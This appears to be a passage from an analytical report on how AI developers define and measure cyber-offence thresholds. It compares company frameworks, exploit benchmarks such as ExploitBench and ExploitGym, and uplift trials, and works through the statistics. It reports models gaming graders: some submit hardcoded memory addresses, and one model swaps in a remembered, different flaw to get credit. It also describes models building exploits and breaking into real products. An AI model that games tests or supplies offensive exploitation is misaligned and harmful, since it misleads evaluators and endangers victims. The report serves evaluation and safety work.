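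"Hardened" is more difficult to define. Several frameworks refer to targets with "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art" security. The Frontier Model Forum found so little agreement on best practice that it suggests the industry may have to settle what "state of the art" means. Testers currently use these words differently. *ExploitBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of V8 flaws, treats V8 itself as a hardened target. Irregular seems to use a stricter standard. In its tests, Sol found a zero-day that let a malicious app read and delete other apps' files on current phones from a major manufacturer, including phones with the latest security updates. Irregular still concluded that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets.

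A developer could avoid much of this by replacing the word with a list specifying the software version, the protections switched on, and whether anyone is watching for an attack. The list would need regular updates, but two teams could at least tell whether they had tested the same thing.

Security teams commonly grade flaws from low to critical, according to the damage an attacker could do with them. By "all severity levels", OpenAI probably means that the flaws a model finds must include the most severe ones. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws, which cannot be what OpenAI intends. Even on the likelier reading, a flaw's grade depends partly on the skill of whoever examines it. One researcher may only manage to crash the program and report the flaw as minor, while another uses the same flaw to take control. *ExploitBench* mentions cases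 in which experienced researchers expected much less from a flaw than Mythos Preview achieved with it.

No test is completely "without human intervention", since somebody has to choose the target and start the run. It is hard to say which later contributions disqualify a result. Expert advice on where to look surely does. A reminder to keep going is a less clear case, and it can have a large effect. ExploitBench ran every model twice, once alone and once with automatic prompts that contained no hacking knowledge. The prompts told a model to submit its work if it had not done so for fifty turns, to consolidate its progress when three quarters of its budget was gone, and to continue if it stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control over V8's memory on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

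In its plain-language summary of Astra's rating, OpenAI says that the model can work "without a person guiding each step". This condition is weaker than the formal one, which rules out human intervention. A model that needs a person to step in twice a day could meet the first but not the second. The summary also leaves out severity. OpenAI quotes the formal wording later in the document and finds that Astra meets it, so the looser version may only be meant for general readers.

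### Partial credit on ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8 that Google has since fixed. The model receives the flawed code, a short description and the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw, only turn it into an exploit. V8's own sandbox, which keeps a website's code away from the rest of the program's memory, stays on.

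The benchmark divides this work into 16 capability flags in five tiers. The table shows the number of the 41 flaws on which each of two models reached each tier in at least one of three runs, without the extra prompts.

| Tier | What the model has done | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Made V8 run the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 |
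| 3 | Gained limited control of memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | Got past the sandbox to the program's other memory | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | Redirected the program or ran code of its own choice | 2 | 18 | 1 |

The models differ mostly in the upper tiers. A test that stopped at crashes, as many earlier ones did, would have put GPT-5.5 at 27 and Mythos Preview at 37. In the top tier, Mythos Preview used 18 flaws to run its own code. GPT-5.5 redirected the program once but did not run its own code in any of these runs.

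Software awards the flags, with no human or AI judge. For the upper tiers, it runs each exploit three times, with the program's memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. A model therefore can't earn credit by finding the right memory address once and writing it into the answer. *ExploitBench* reports that models tried something of this kind in 429 submissions and got no credit.

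OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each of the 41 flaws, scores each flaw, and averages the 41 scores into one percentage. A flaw's score is 100% if any attempt runs arbitrary code. Otherwise, it is the number of different flags the model earned over the five attempts, divided by 16.

Suppose a model achieves code execution on 20 flaws and earns half the flags on each of the other 21. Its score is

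(20 × 1 + 21 × 0.5) / 41 = 30.5 / 41 ≈ 74%

although it fully exploited only 49% of the flaws. A second model that earned 12 flags on every flaw, but never ran its own code, would score 75%. It would rank above the first model without having completed a single exploit. Even a model that never got past the sandbox could reach 56%, because the three lowest tiers contain nine of the 16 flags.

Partial credit still helps show when a model is getting close to a threshold. If a developer counted only completed exploits, a model that kept failing at the last step would score the same as one that could not trigger the flaw, and its first success would come as a surprise. But when the threshold is defined by break-ins, the number of completed exploits determines whether a model has reached it, and readers can't work out that number if the developer publishes only the average score.

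Allowing more attempts also raises the chance of success. If a model has a 30% chance of exploiting a certain flaw on each independent attempt, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in five. OpenAI's five-attempt scores are therefore not comparable with the three-run results in *ExploitBench*. News reports used an even looser count when they credited Mythos Preview with 21 successes. Cheng and colleagues explain that this figure combines the runs with and without extra prompts, which produced 16 and 18 successes separately.

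Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting, though OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the result. To get that score, the model had to run its own code inside V8 in all 41 tasks. In at least one, it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Each success would be roughly equivalent to an attacker taking over one tab in a user's browser. To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker would also have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, which ExploitBench does not include. The benchmark also does not test whether an exploit works on a slightly different version of the software or can avoid security tools.

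### All or nothing on ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to scoring and covers a wider range of software. It contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The version OpenAI uses has 869. For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and must develop that input into a working exploit, then use the exploit on a separate machine to retrieve a secret string. A model that does everything except retrieve the string scores zero.

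On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%. Each score is the share of tasks in which the model completed an exploit, so GPT-6 Cyber completed about 420. The imaginary model with 74% on ExploitBench would have scored 49% under ExploitGym's rule. Astra's actual scores, 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, are further apart, but the two benchmarks also differ in the flaws they use and the material they give the model at the start.

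ExploitGym adds a condition that fits poorly with a threshold about break-ins. After the model retrieves the string, an AI judge reads through the attempt and rejects it if the model used a flaw other than the intended one, perhaps an easier one. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings but used the intended flaw for only 157. The lower number is the better measure of how well the model exploits a flaw it is given. For the owner of the machine, though, all 226 were break-ins, so the higher number is more relevant to a threshold about what the system can get into.

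Testers can also switch standard protections on or off for each task. They were off in the main comparison, and Wang and colleagues found that switching them on reduced success rates substantially but not to zero. An ExploitGym score is therefore weak evidence of ability against hardened targets unless the tester states which protections were on. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task, while OpenAI capped the amount of text and set no time limit, so Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898 cannot be compared with Astra's 42.4%.

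### Real products with no set route

ExploitBench and ExploitGym start from a known flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite that instead gives the model a real product and a goal. The products include phones, databases, web services and image-processing software, with their normal defences in place where the test setup allows. Irregular plants no flaws in them. It sets the starting position and the goal, and lets the model look for any way to achieve it. For example, the model might have to copy a file from a phone's download folder using only the access of an ordinary app. As in a CTF, the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string.

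Irregular also records partial progress. On some phones it installs an app with a distinctive name that should not be accessible from the browser. If that name appears in the model's output during an attack through the browser, the model has probably bypassed the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

This design matches the wording of the thresholds more closely than the other two benchmarks do, but difficulty is hard to measure because nobody knows the route to a successful attack. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge from features such as how thoroughly experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably need, then checks its predictions against models' results. Individual predictions can be wrong, which may be why Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Medium" ones.

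The difficulty also changes over time. Some challenges get harder as manufacturers fix flaws and add protections, and others get easier as researchers publish new techniques. Irregular warns that a June run and a September run are not comparable, even on the same version of the suite.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. It solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in July 2026, or 9.6%, and 34 of 226 in September, or 15%. If Sol solved the same 19 again and no other old challenges, it must have solved 15 of the 29 new ones, a much higher rate than before. The new challenges may have been easier, or Irregular may have found a better scaffold for the model. Sol's average success rate on CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, was 28% in the first assessment and about 27% in the second, which is slight evidence against a better scaffold. A developer that had set its threshold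 at 15% would have placed Sol below the line in July and on it in September.

Irregular's account of individual break-ins is in some ways more informative than the percentages. Besides the phone flaw, Sol found one in a widely used database system. It let someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server and change data at will. Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting this flaw would typically take an experienced practitioner several days. It adds that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws Sol discovered.

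OpenAI's models were therefore exploiting zero-days in important real products at least two generations before the company declared one of them Critical. Astra was the first to receive that rating, after solving 86 FrontierCyber challenges to Sol's 34. Astra differed from its predecessors in how many systems it could break into and how well protected those systems were, and the words "many" and "hardened" don't specify a threshold for either.

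GPT-6 Cyber has since found flaws in the Firefox browser and in Linux. Experts have searched both for years, so finding anything new in them is good evidence of skill. These discoveries are less useful for placing a model on a scale, because a list of them doesn't show how many searches failed, and the results depend on which software the operators chose, how long they searched and how lucky they were. Finding a flaw also doesn't mean an attacker can use it to break in. Irregular notes that the flawed code may not run in the product's normal setup, or that an attacker may have no way to reach it.

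### Excellence at one kind of flaw

Lee, who helped build ExploitBench and has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the records of Mythos Preview's attempts. He concluded that the model worked like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder. ExploitBench reports that, for one flaw, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to execute reliably. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while existing public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time.

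Brumley, writing for Bugcrowd, considers the model comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist. He places it below the best V8 experts but above most security researchers who might attempt such a target. Bugcrowd sells training environments that teach hacking skills to AI models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the models' progress. Still, his judgement is close to Lee's, and the 18 completed exploits support both.

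One objection is that a specialist in browser engines is not a hacker of general professional ability. V8 is one program, and its flaws have a good deal in common. The results from ExploitGym suggest that skill varies with the target. Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in both ordinary programs and V8, but only 6% of those in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 did worse on ordinary programs (14%) and V8 (15%), but better on the kernel (11%). The ranking of the two models would therefore depend on whether the threshold was tied to browser engines or kernels.

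Exploitation is also a small part of an intrusion. Irregular found that Sol was unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish and had trouble making quick decisions. It succeeded 56% of the time in tests of avoiding detection, compared with 91% in finding and exploiting flaws, and a company that employed it as a penetration tester would soon notice these gaps.

The objection holds against anyone who infers professional-level ability from a browser benchmark. It is weaker against a threshold based on break-ins, which doesn't require general ability. A working exploit for a popular browser is dangerous even if the model that wrote it can do nothing else, because a criminal group that already knows how to move through networks and collect ransoms can do the rest. OpenAI's first condition for Critical reflects this, since it requires only exploits, not the rest of the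 attack. But it requires them in "many" systems, and if that means many different kinds of system, 41 successes against V8 would count as only one kind.

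## Defining the line by what the system adds to an attacker

Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker, so it depends on who is using the model as well as on the model itself. Comparing a model with professionals, or counting the systems it can break into, describes only the model.

Suppose the thief who wants the veterinary clinics' records is persuasive on the telephone but cannot write code. A mediocre model that can turn a published flaw into a doctored picture supplies the missing skill. The model might rank far below a penetration tester and fail against any well-protected network, but one more person can now rob the clinics. A state agency with its own exploit developers would gain almost nothing from the same model, and might not gain much from a far better one. If a threshold is meant to prevent harm, there is a good case for defining it by how many more people can do serious damage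 with the system's help, and how much more damage they can do.

Real attacks give this view some support. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent found ways into the networks, collected passwords and drafted the ransom notes. Models were only starting to solve the hardest of AISI's hacking tasks around then, so a model can assist a serious crime well before it matches experts. But nobody knows how many of the 17 organisations the criminal could have stolen from with ordinary tools, so how much the agent added is unknown.

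Another of their cases is evidence against the idea that states gain little. A Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group may well have had people who could do this work, but not at the same speed and scale. AI may mainly help skilled attackers run more operations, and a test that records only whether an expert succeeds would not measure this. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

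### How the companies word it

Almost all current thresholds involve uplift in some form, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but companies differ on whom the model must help and with what. The table compares five companies' thresholds. The Amazon and Microsoft wording was in force in January 2026, and Anthropic used its wording until February 2026. Google's wording comes from the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its DeepMind laboratory. OpenAI's comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for Californian and European law and overlaps with its Preparedness Framework.

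| Company and level | Attacker | Compared with | What the model helps with | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Other public research or tools | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation | "Material" |
| Microsoft, High | Low- to medium-skilled | Not stated | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | "Meaningful" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Not stated | Exploiting major flaws (low-skilled), or new strategies against hardened targets (expert) | "Meaningful" for the low-skilled |
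| Google | Not stated | No generative AI | High-impact attacks | "Sufficient" for extra harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Sophisticated destructive attacks | "Significantly" enhance or automate |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to hacking at scale | "Substantial" |

Amazon is the most specific about the attacker. Its example is someone with an "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive hacking, who would probably fall between AISI's technical non-expert and its apprentice. To cross Amazon's line, a model must help this person both discover new flaws and automate exploiting them. The mediocre model that helped the thief would not qualify, because it only exploited a flaw that someone else had published.

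Microsoft's High and Critical levels are hard to tell apart. One of Microsoft's examples of High is a model that helps someone by discovering chains of zero-day exploits. If that person has little skill, the model would also seem to meet the first condition for Critical, which concerns low-skilled attackers who find and exploit major flaws. The second condition for Critical covers experts, whom most frameworks leave out.

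Google does not say whom the model must help, although its threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors". A footnote says that Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do. Google could therefore release a model that reached the threshold by giving attackers far more help than a search engine does, because a competitor's public model already gives them as much.

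Anthropic's wording still appears in the Forum's report of 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate compliance framework, published under California's SB 53, that sorts models into tiers of ability.

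OpenAI lists a model "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among the risks of hacking. Nearly the same phrase appears in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so it probably comes from the code. OpenAI's middle tier, Tier 2, which a model can reach by helping people, repeats the definition of High in the company's Preparedness Framework but adds that the help must go to "small organizations". The top tier, Tier 3, repeats the definition of Critical and doesn't mention uplift, so a model can reach it by what it can do alone.

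### What testers have to fix first

Testers first have to choose whose uplift to measure. A complete novice may not understand the model's advice well enough to use it, and an expert may not need it, so the largest gain could go to someone in between. Experience with AI also matters, since someone who directs coding agents every day will probably get more from a model than a better hacker who has never used one.

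The tools attackers have without the model are harder to define, because they keep improving. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model that found the Log4Shell flaw would have helped attackers greatly in December 2021 but would add nothing today, because every scanner already detects it. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the model with the tools available at a fixed date. OpenAI does this for biological weapons, using the tools available in 2021, but not for its hacking tiers. Anthropic does it for novel biological and chemical weapons, using the best AI models of 2023.

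Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If five successive models each raised novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, the rate would climb from 20% to 45%, even though no single release had made much difference. But withholding a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already download protects nobody. A developer could report how each model compares with a fixed baseline, to show how much the danger has grown, and with the systems already available, to show what withholding the model would achieve.

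A trial's result can depend on the task it sets. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two biology trials with seemingly conflicting results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the laboratory work themselves, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of stages. A hacking trial that asked only for a plan of attack might similarly overstate how much AI helps an attacker.

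Finally, the line depends on how much improvement counts. The five companies each use a different word for this amount, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must rely on judgement until the industry agrees on what "significant" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all twelve got less than 25%.

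A few developers have proposed numerical thresholds. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, defined its threshold partly as a tenfold fall in a malicious expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure. Numbers like these are easier to test than "meaningful", but the effect of a tenfold fall in cost depends on the starting cost. If an attack falls from $10 million to $1 million, many more criminal groups can afford it. A fall from $1,000 to $100 adds few new attackers, because almost any criminal could already afford $1,000.

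### A small trial, worked through

Suppose a developer recruits 200 novices and gives each a day to break into a copy of the clinics' network. It randomly assigns half of them to work with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, and gives the other half the model as well. Of the 100 novices without the model, 20 succeed, compared with 35 of the 100 who have it.

The difference is 15 percentage points:

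35% − 20% = 15 points

The ratio is 1.75:

35% / 20% = 1.75

The developer could also report an odds ratio, as in the trial of virus procedures:

(0.35/0.65) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 2.15

A press release could therefore describe the same result as 15 points, 75% more successes or more than double the odds.

None of these figures shows whether the model has crossed a threshold, because none of the five companies gives a number to compare them with. It is also unclear which figure a company should use. If the success rate rose from 1% to 16%, the difference would still be 15 points, but the ratio would be 16. With a rise from 1% to 1.75%, the ratio would still be 1.75, but only one more person in 133 would succeed. For a common crime such as ransomware, the difference is more useful because it shows how many extra victims to expect. For an attack that almost nobody can carry out today, even a small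 difference may matter a lot.

The result is also uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 27 points. With 40 in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about −4 to 34, so the developer could not rule out that the model had no effect. The developer would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point effect at the usual 5% significance level.

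"Significant" means something different in statistics than in the companies' thresholds. A large enough trial could show a statistically significant gain of one percentage point that no policymaker would worry about, and a small trial could miss a gain that ought to stop a release.

### Controlled trials

The invented example is a controlled trial, which the Frontier Model Forum also calls an uplift study. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example by being more determined. Randomly assigning who gets the model tends to even out such differences between the groups, so the developer can attribute a large enough gap in results to the model.

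In its list of published evaluations, which it describes as incomplete, the Forum labels only two documents as uplift studies of hacking: Meta's CyberSecEval 3 and its technical report on the Llama 3 models, both from 2024. They describe a trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge using the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly with the model.

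That trial is weak evidence even about Llama 3. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the two challenges could have changed the second result. With 31 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It provides almost no evidence about current models, because they can carry out an attack themselves, whereas Meta's volunteers used Llama 3 as an assistant.

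Trials with novices may become less necessary as models work more independently. If a model can break into the clinics' network on 60% of its attempts with no help, a novice who knows how to start it should succeed about as often, unless the model refuses or the novice interferes. The model's own success rate is then a fair estimate of what the least skilled user could achieve with it. Developers would still need trials to measure how much the model helps an expert, who may combine it with private tools, notice its mistakes or run several operations at once.

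### Bottleneck assessments

Testing the model only on the steps that usually stop attackers takes less work. In a bottleneck assessment, as described by the Frontier Model Forum, specialists identify abilities that would remove an obstacle to severe harm, and testers then check whether the model has them. The Forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, discovering zero-days, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a hardened target on its own.

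The reason for concentrating on bottlenecks is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of finding out what software the clinics use, a 5% chance of building a working exploit, and a 50% chance of reaching the records once inside. If the three chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 2% of the time:

0.90 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.25%

A model that makes the first step certain raises the whole attack's chance of success only from 2.25% to 2.5%. A model that raises the chance of building an exploit to 50% increases the attack's chance of success tenfold, to 22.5%. The first model might still score higher on a test of general hacking knowledge.

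Developers can run bottleneck tests on every new version of a model without recruiting anyone. But the tests depend on specialists choosing the right bottlenecks, and their choice can go out of date. Once most attackers can build exploits, getting from the first computer to the records may become the step that stops them. The tests also don't show that a novice could use what the model produces. An exploit that works in the laboratory is of little use to someone who can't adapt it to the clinics' version of the software.

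An August 2025 version of METR's template uses a comparison with experts as a proxy for uplift. It sets the threshold at a 50% success rate on hacking tasks that take a median expert eight hours, on the grounds that a model that meets it would significantly reduce barriers to sophisticated attacks. That is plausible, but the time a task takes doesn't show whether it is a bottleneck for attackers. A model might meet the threshold on tasks that criminals can already pay somebody else to do.

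### From ability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift shows only how much better people get at a task. CSIS uses a metaphor of ladders and gates to link this improvement to harm. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder consists of what the attacker already has, such as skill, money, equipment and access, and AI can add some of the missing rungs.

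For the thief, the gate is copying the clinics' records. A persuasive telephone manner and the model's exploit are both rungs, but the thief may still lack a way to gain an administrator's powers. CSIS recommends that evaluators record the outcome, the attacker's existing resources, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It also recommends recording the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. This would clearly improve on the wording of most thresholds, because developers would have to name the attacker and the task. This approach also helps explain why hacking worries people sooner than nuclear weapons do. A model can supply most of what an intruder needs, because the whole operation takes place on computers, but it can't supply enriched uranium.

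The image provides no way to measure distance, however, so two evaluators could agree on every rung and still disagree about whether the thief was close to the gate. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, which would add numbers. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of a model's malware, and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Assessors give every node a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

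A network with two nodes is enough to show the method. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model really helps novices. If it does, a novice's attack succeeds 35% of the time, and if not, 20%. The overall chance of success is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 27.5%

The model then passes a bottleneck test that the assessor would expect 80% of helpful models to pass, but only 30% of unhelpful ones. The probability that the model helps rises to

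(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

and a novice's chance of success rises to about 31%.

A realistic network would also cover how many people attempt attacks and how much damage the attacks do. Suppose 1,000 novices try each year and one success in 10,000 causes a severe incident. If 31% succeed with the model's help, the assessor would expect about 0.03 severe incidents a year, compared with 0.02 without it. If the model also tempted 2,000 more people to try, the figure would be about 0.09. The number of attackers would then matter more than the improvement in their success rate, but a controlled trial can't measure that number because the researchers decide how many people take part.

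### Guessed probabilities

Most of these numbers are guesses. Nobody knows whether one successful attack in 10,000 causes a severe incident. If the figure were one in 1,000, the example would imply a severe incident about every three years, and if it were one in 100,000, about every three hundred years. An assessor who wanted a particular answer could get it by changing this one number.

When data are scarce, combining them with an expert's estimate gives a result that still depends heavily on the expert's confidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as if it came from a sample, with a size that reflects that confidence. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of novices' attacks succeed, but only 2 of 40 recorded attacks did. If the estimate counts as 10 observations, the combined figure is (3 + 2)/50, or 10%. If it counts as 100, the figure is (30 + 2)/140, or 23%.

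Jackson and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. They answer that Bayesian networks have been useful in other areas with few data, such as ship collisions and chemical plant accidents. The comparison is imperfect because criminals change their methods when defences improve. They also suggest checking whether a network would have predicted known cases, such as the theft from 17 organisations, but one or two dramatic cases can't show whether its probabilities are accurate.

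A better defence of the network is that a threshold in words depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. A company that decides a model gives "meaningful" help has assumed something about who will use it and what they will attack. With a network, critics can change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion still holds. Some comparisons don't depend on the least reliable guesses. In the example, the new model raises the expected number of severe incidents by about half, whether one successful attack in 1,000 or one in 100,000 causes a severe incident, because that rate multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

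Networks are therefore more trustworthy for comparing models, or for deciding which data to collect next, than for estimating the absolute level of risk. But a threshold for intolerable risk requires an absolute level. Jackson and colleagues accept that where to set the threshold is a question for society, not a statistical one.

### Help for defenders

Another objection is that the model also helps defenders, so counting only what it adds to attackers overstates the harm. Google gives this some weight, recommending only moderately strict protection against theft for a model that reaches its hacking threshold, partly because automated defence could limit the damage if somebody stole the model.

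Evidence suggests that AI does help defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes, according to CSIS. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Neither example shows that defenders gain as much as attackers do. Finding a flaw before criminals do prevents no attacks until the software's owner installs the fix, and a break-in can be reconstructed only after it has happened.

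Whether the benefits cancel out depends on how many potential victims use the model. Suppose it raises novices' success rate from 20% to 35% against clinics that do nothing, but lowers it to 15% against clinics that use AI to find and fix their flaws. If attackers choose clinics at random and 60% of clinics use the model, the average success rate is

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 35% = 23%

which is still worse than before. The average returns to 20% only if three quarters of the clinics adopt it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced AI defences may be available only to well-resourced organisations, so small businesses could be the last to benefit. If attackers can also tell which clinics are unprotected, they will concentrate on those, and their success rate will stay near 35% until few such clinics are left.

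## Whether a score reflects the ability

Whichever definition a developer chooses, it has to infer the ability from a score, and the score can overstate or understate that ability. A model may do well because the tasks have become too easy for it or because it memorized a published flaw. It may do badly because it stopped too early or because the grader rejected good work.

### Tests that models outgrow

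OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on CTF challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its CTF collection as saturated, along with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of known flaws in web applications.

Other tests have become outdated as quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private set of challenges with a hard tier that almost every model failed until mid-2025. By late autumn, the best models were solving about 60% of it. On Cybench, the public CTF benchmark, the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On ExploitBench, the best model fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score by September. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing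 tests*, from July 2026, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

A test that separates weak models well can be useless for separating strong ones. Suppose three models have 50% time horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours, and that each model's odds of success double whenever a task's length halves. The table shows how often they would solve short and long tasks.

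| Model's 50% horizon | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 94.1% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 98.5% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 99.6% | 80% |

On a test of 40 short tasks, the first model would fail about two on average, and the others would each fail less than one. The 16-hour model could easily outscore the 64-hour one by chance. If the threshold were a 32-hour horizon, results on the short tasks could not show which of the two had crossed it, but results on the long tasks could.

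An easy test is useful for ruling models out. A model that fails half of the 15-minute tasks is far from a 32-hour horizon, so the developer can skip the expensive tests. A high score means only that the developer needs harder tasks. Very hard tests can't distinguish between models that all fail them. When every model scored near zero on Irregular's hard tier, the scores did not show which model was closest to solving it.

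The highest possible score may also be unknown. Wang and colleagues didn't have a working exploit for every flaw in ExploitGym, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the tasks, or about 420 of 869. If only 500 of the flaws were exploitable, those 420 would be 84% of the tasks that any model could solve.

When models' success rates become too similar to tell them apart, their costs may still differ. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that new benchmarks should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, show why this is useful. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, using about a quarter of the output tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve 68.7%. Evaluators could apply such figures directly to a threshold like Magic's,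 which refers to the cost of an attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold does not include cost, so finding the same exploits for less money would not bring a model closer to it.

### Models that give up too soon

A low score can also mislead, because a model may stop before reaching its limit. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, using ExploitBench and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They allowed up to 2,000 turns (model responses) per attempt.

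One of the models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 32.4% on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, when each attempt ended as soon as the model stopped working. Its score rose to 53.3% when the scaffold prompted it to continue after each stop and summarised its work whenever the record grew too long. It reached 67.0% when the scaffold also started afresh from a summary whenever the model kept stopping, and had the model describe a failure as "not yet" achieved instead of impossible.

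This last change helped correct mistaken judgments about which capabilities were impossible. In the runs without it, MiMo later achieved 13.7% of the capabilities it had judged impossible.

MiMo's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculate for GPT-5.5 on the same flaws from the May results. This doesn't show that MiMo is the better hacker, since GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. There is stronger evidence that one model's score doubled without any retraining. This increase also weakens a conclusion in *ExploitBench*, which attributed the public models' failures more to the limits of their reasoning than to the number of turns. Extra turns alone have limited value, though. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capability flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

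Early stopping can even make a newer model look weaker than its predecessor. On ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The newer model often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. Some models also declined tasks on safety grounds, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times. A developer that relied on these scores might place a model below a threshold that it would cross if an attacker simply told it to keep going or found a way around its refusals.

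### Remembered flaws

The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and security researchers have published accounts of how to exploit some of them. Astra's training data may have included these accounts. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and fix for a V8 flaw from 2023, but Astra failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its own code, and the grader gave it full credit.

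*ExploitBench* discusses this risk, and its grader blocks exploits that rely on a copied memory address. This safeguard could not stop what Astra did, because an exploit built from a remembered flaw can find the right addresses itself and work however the memory is arranged. The researchers also report that models mostly recalled general techniques, as a human specialist would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

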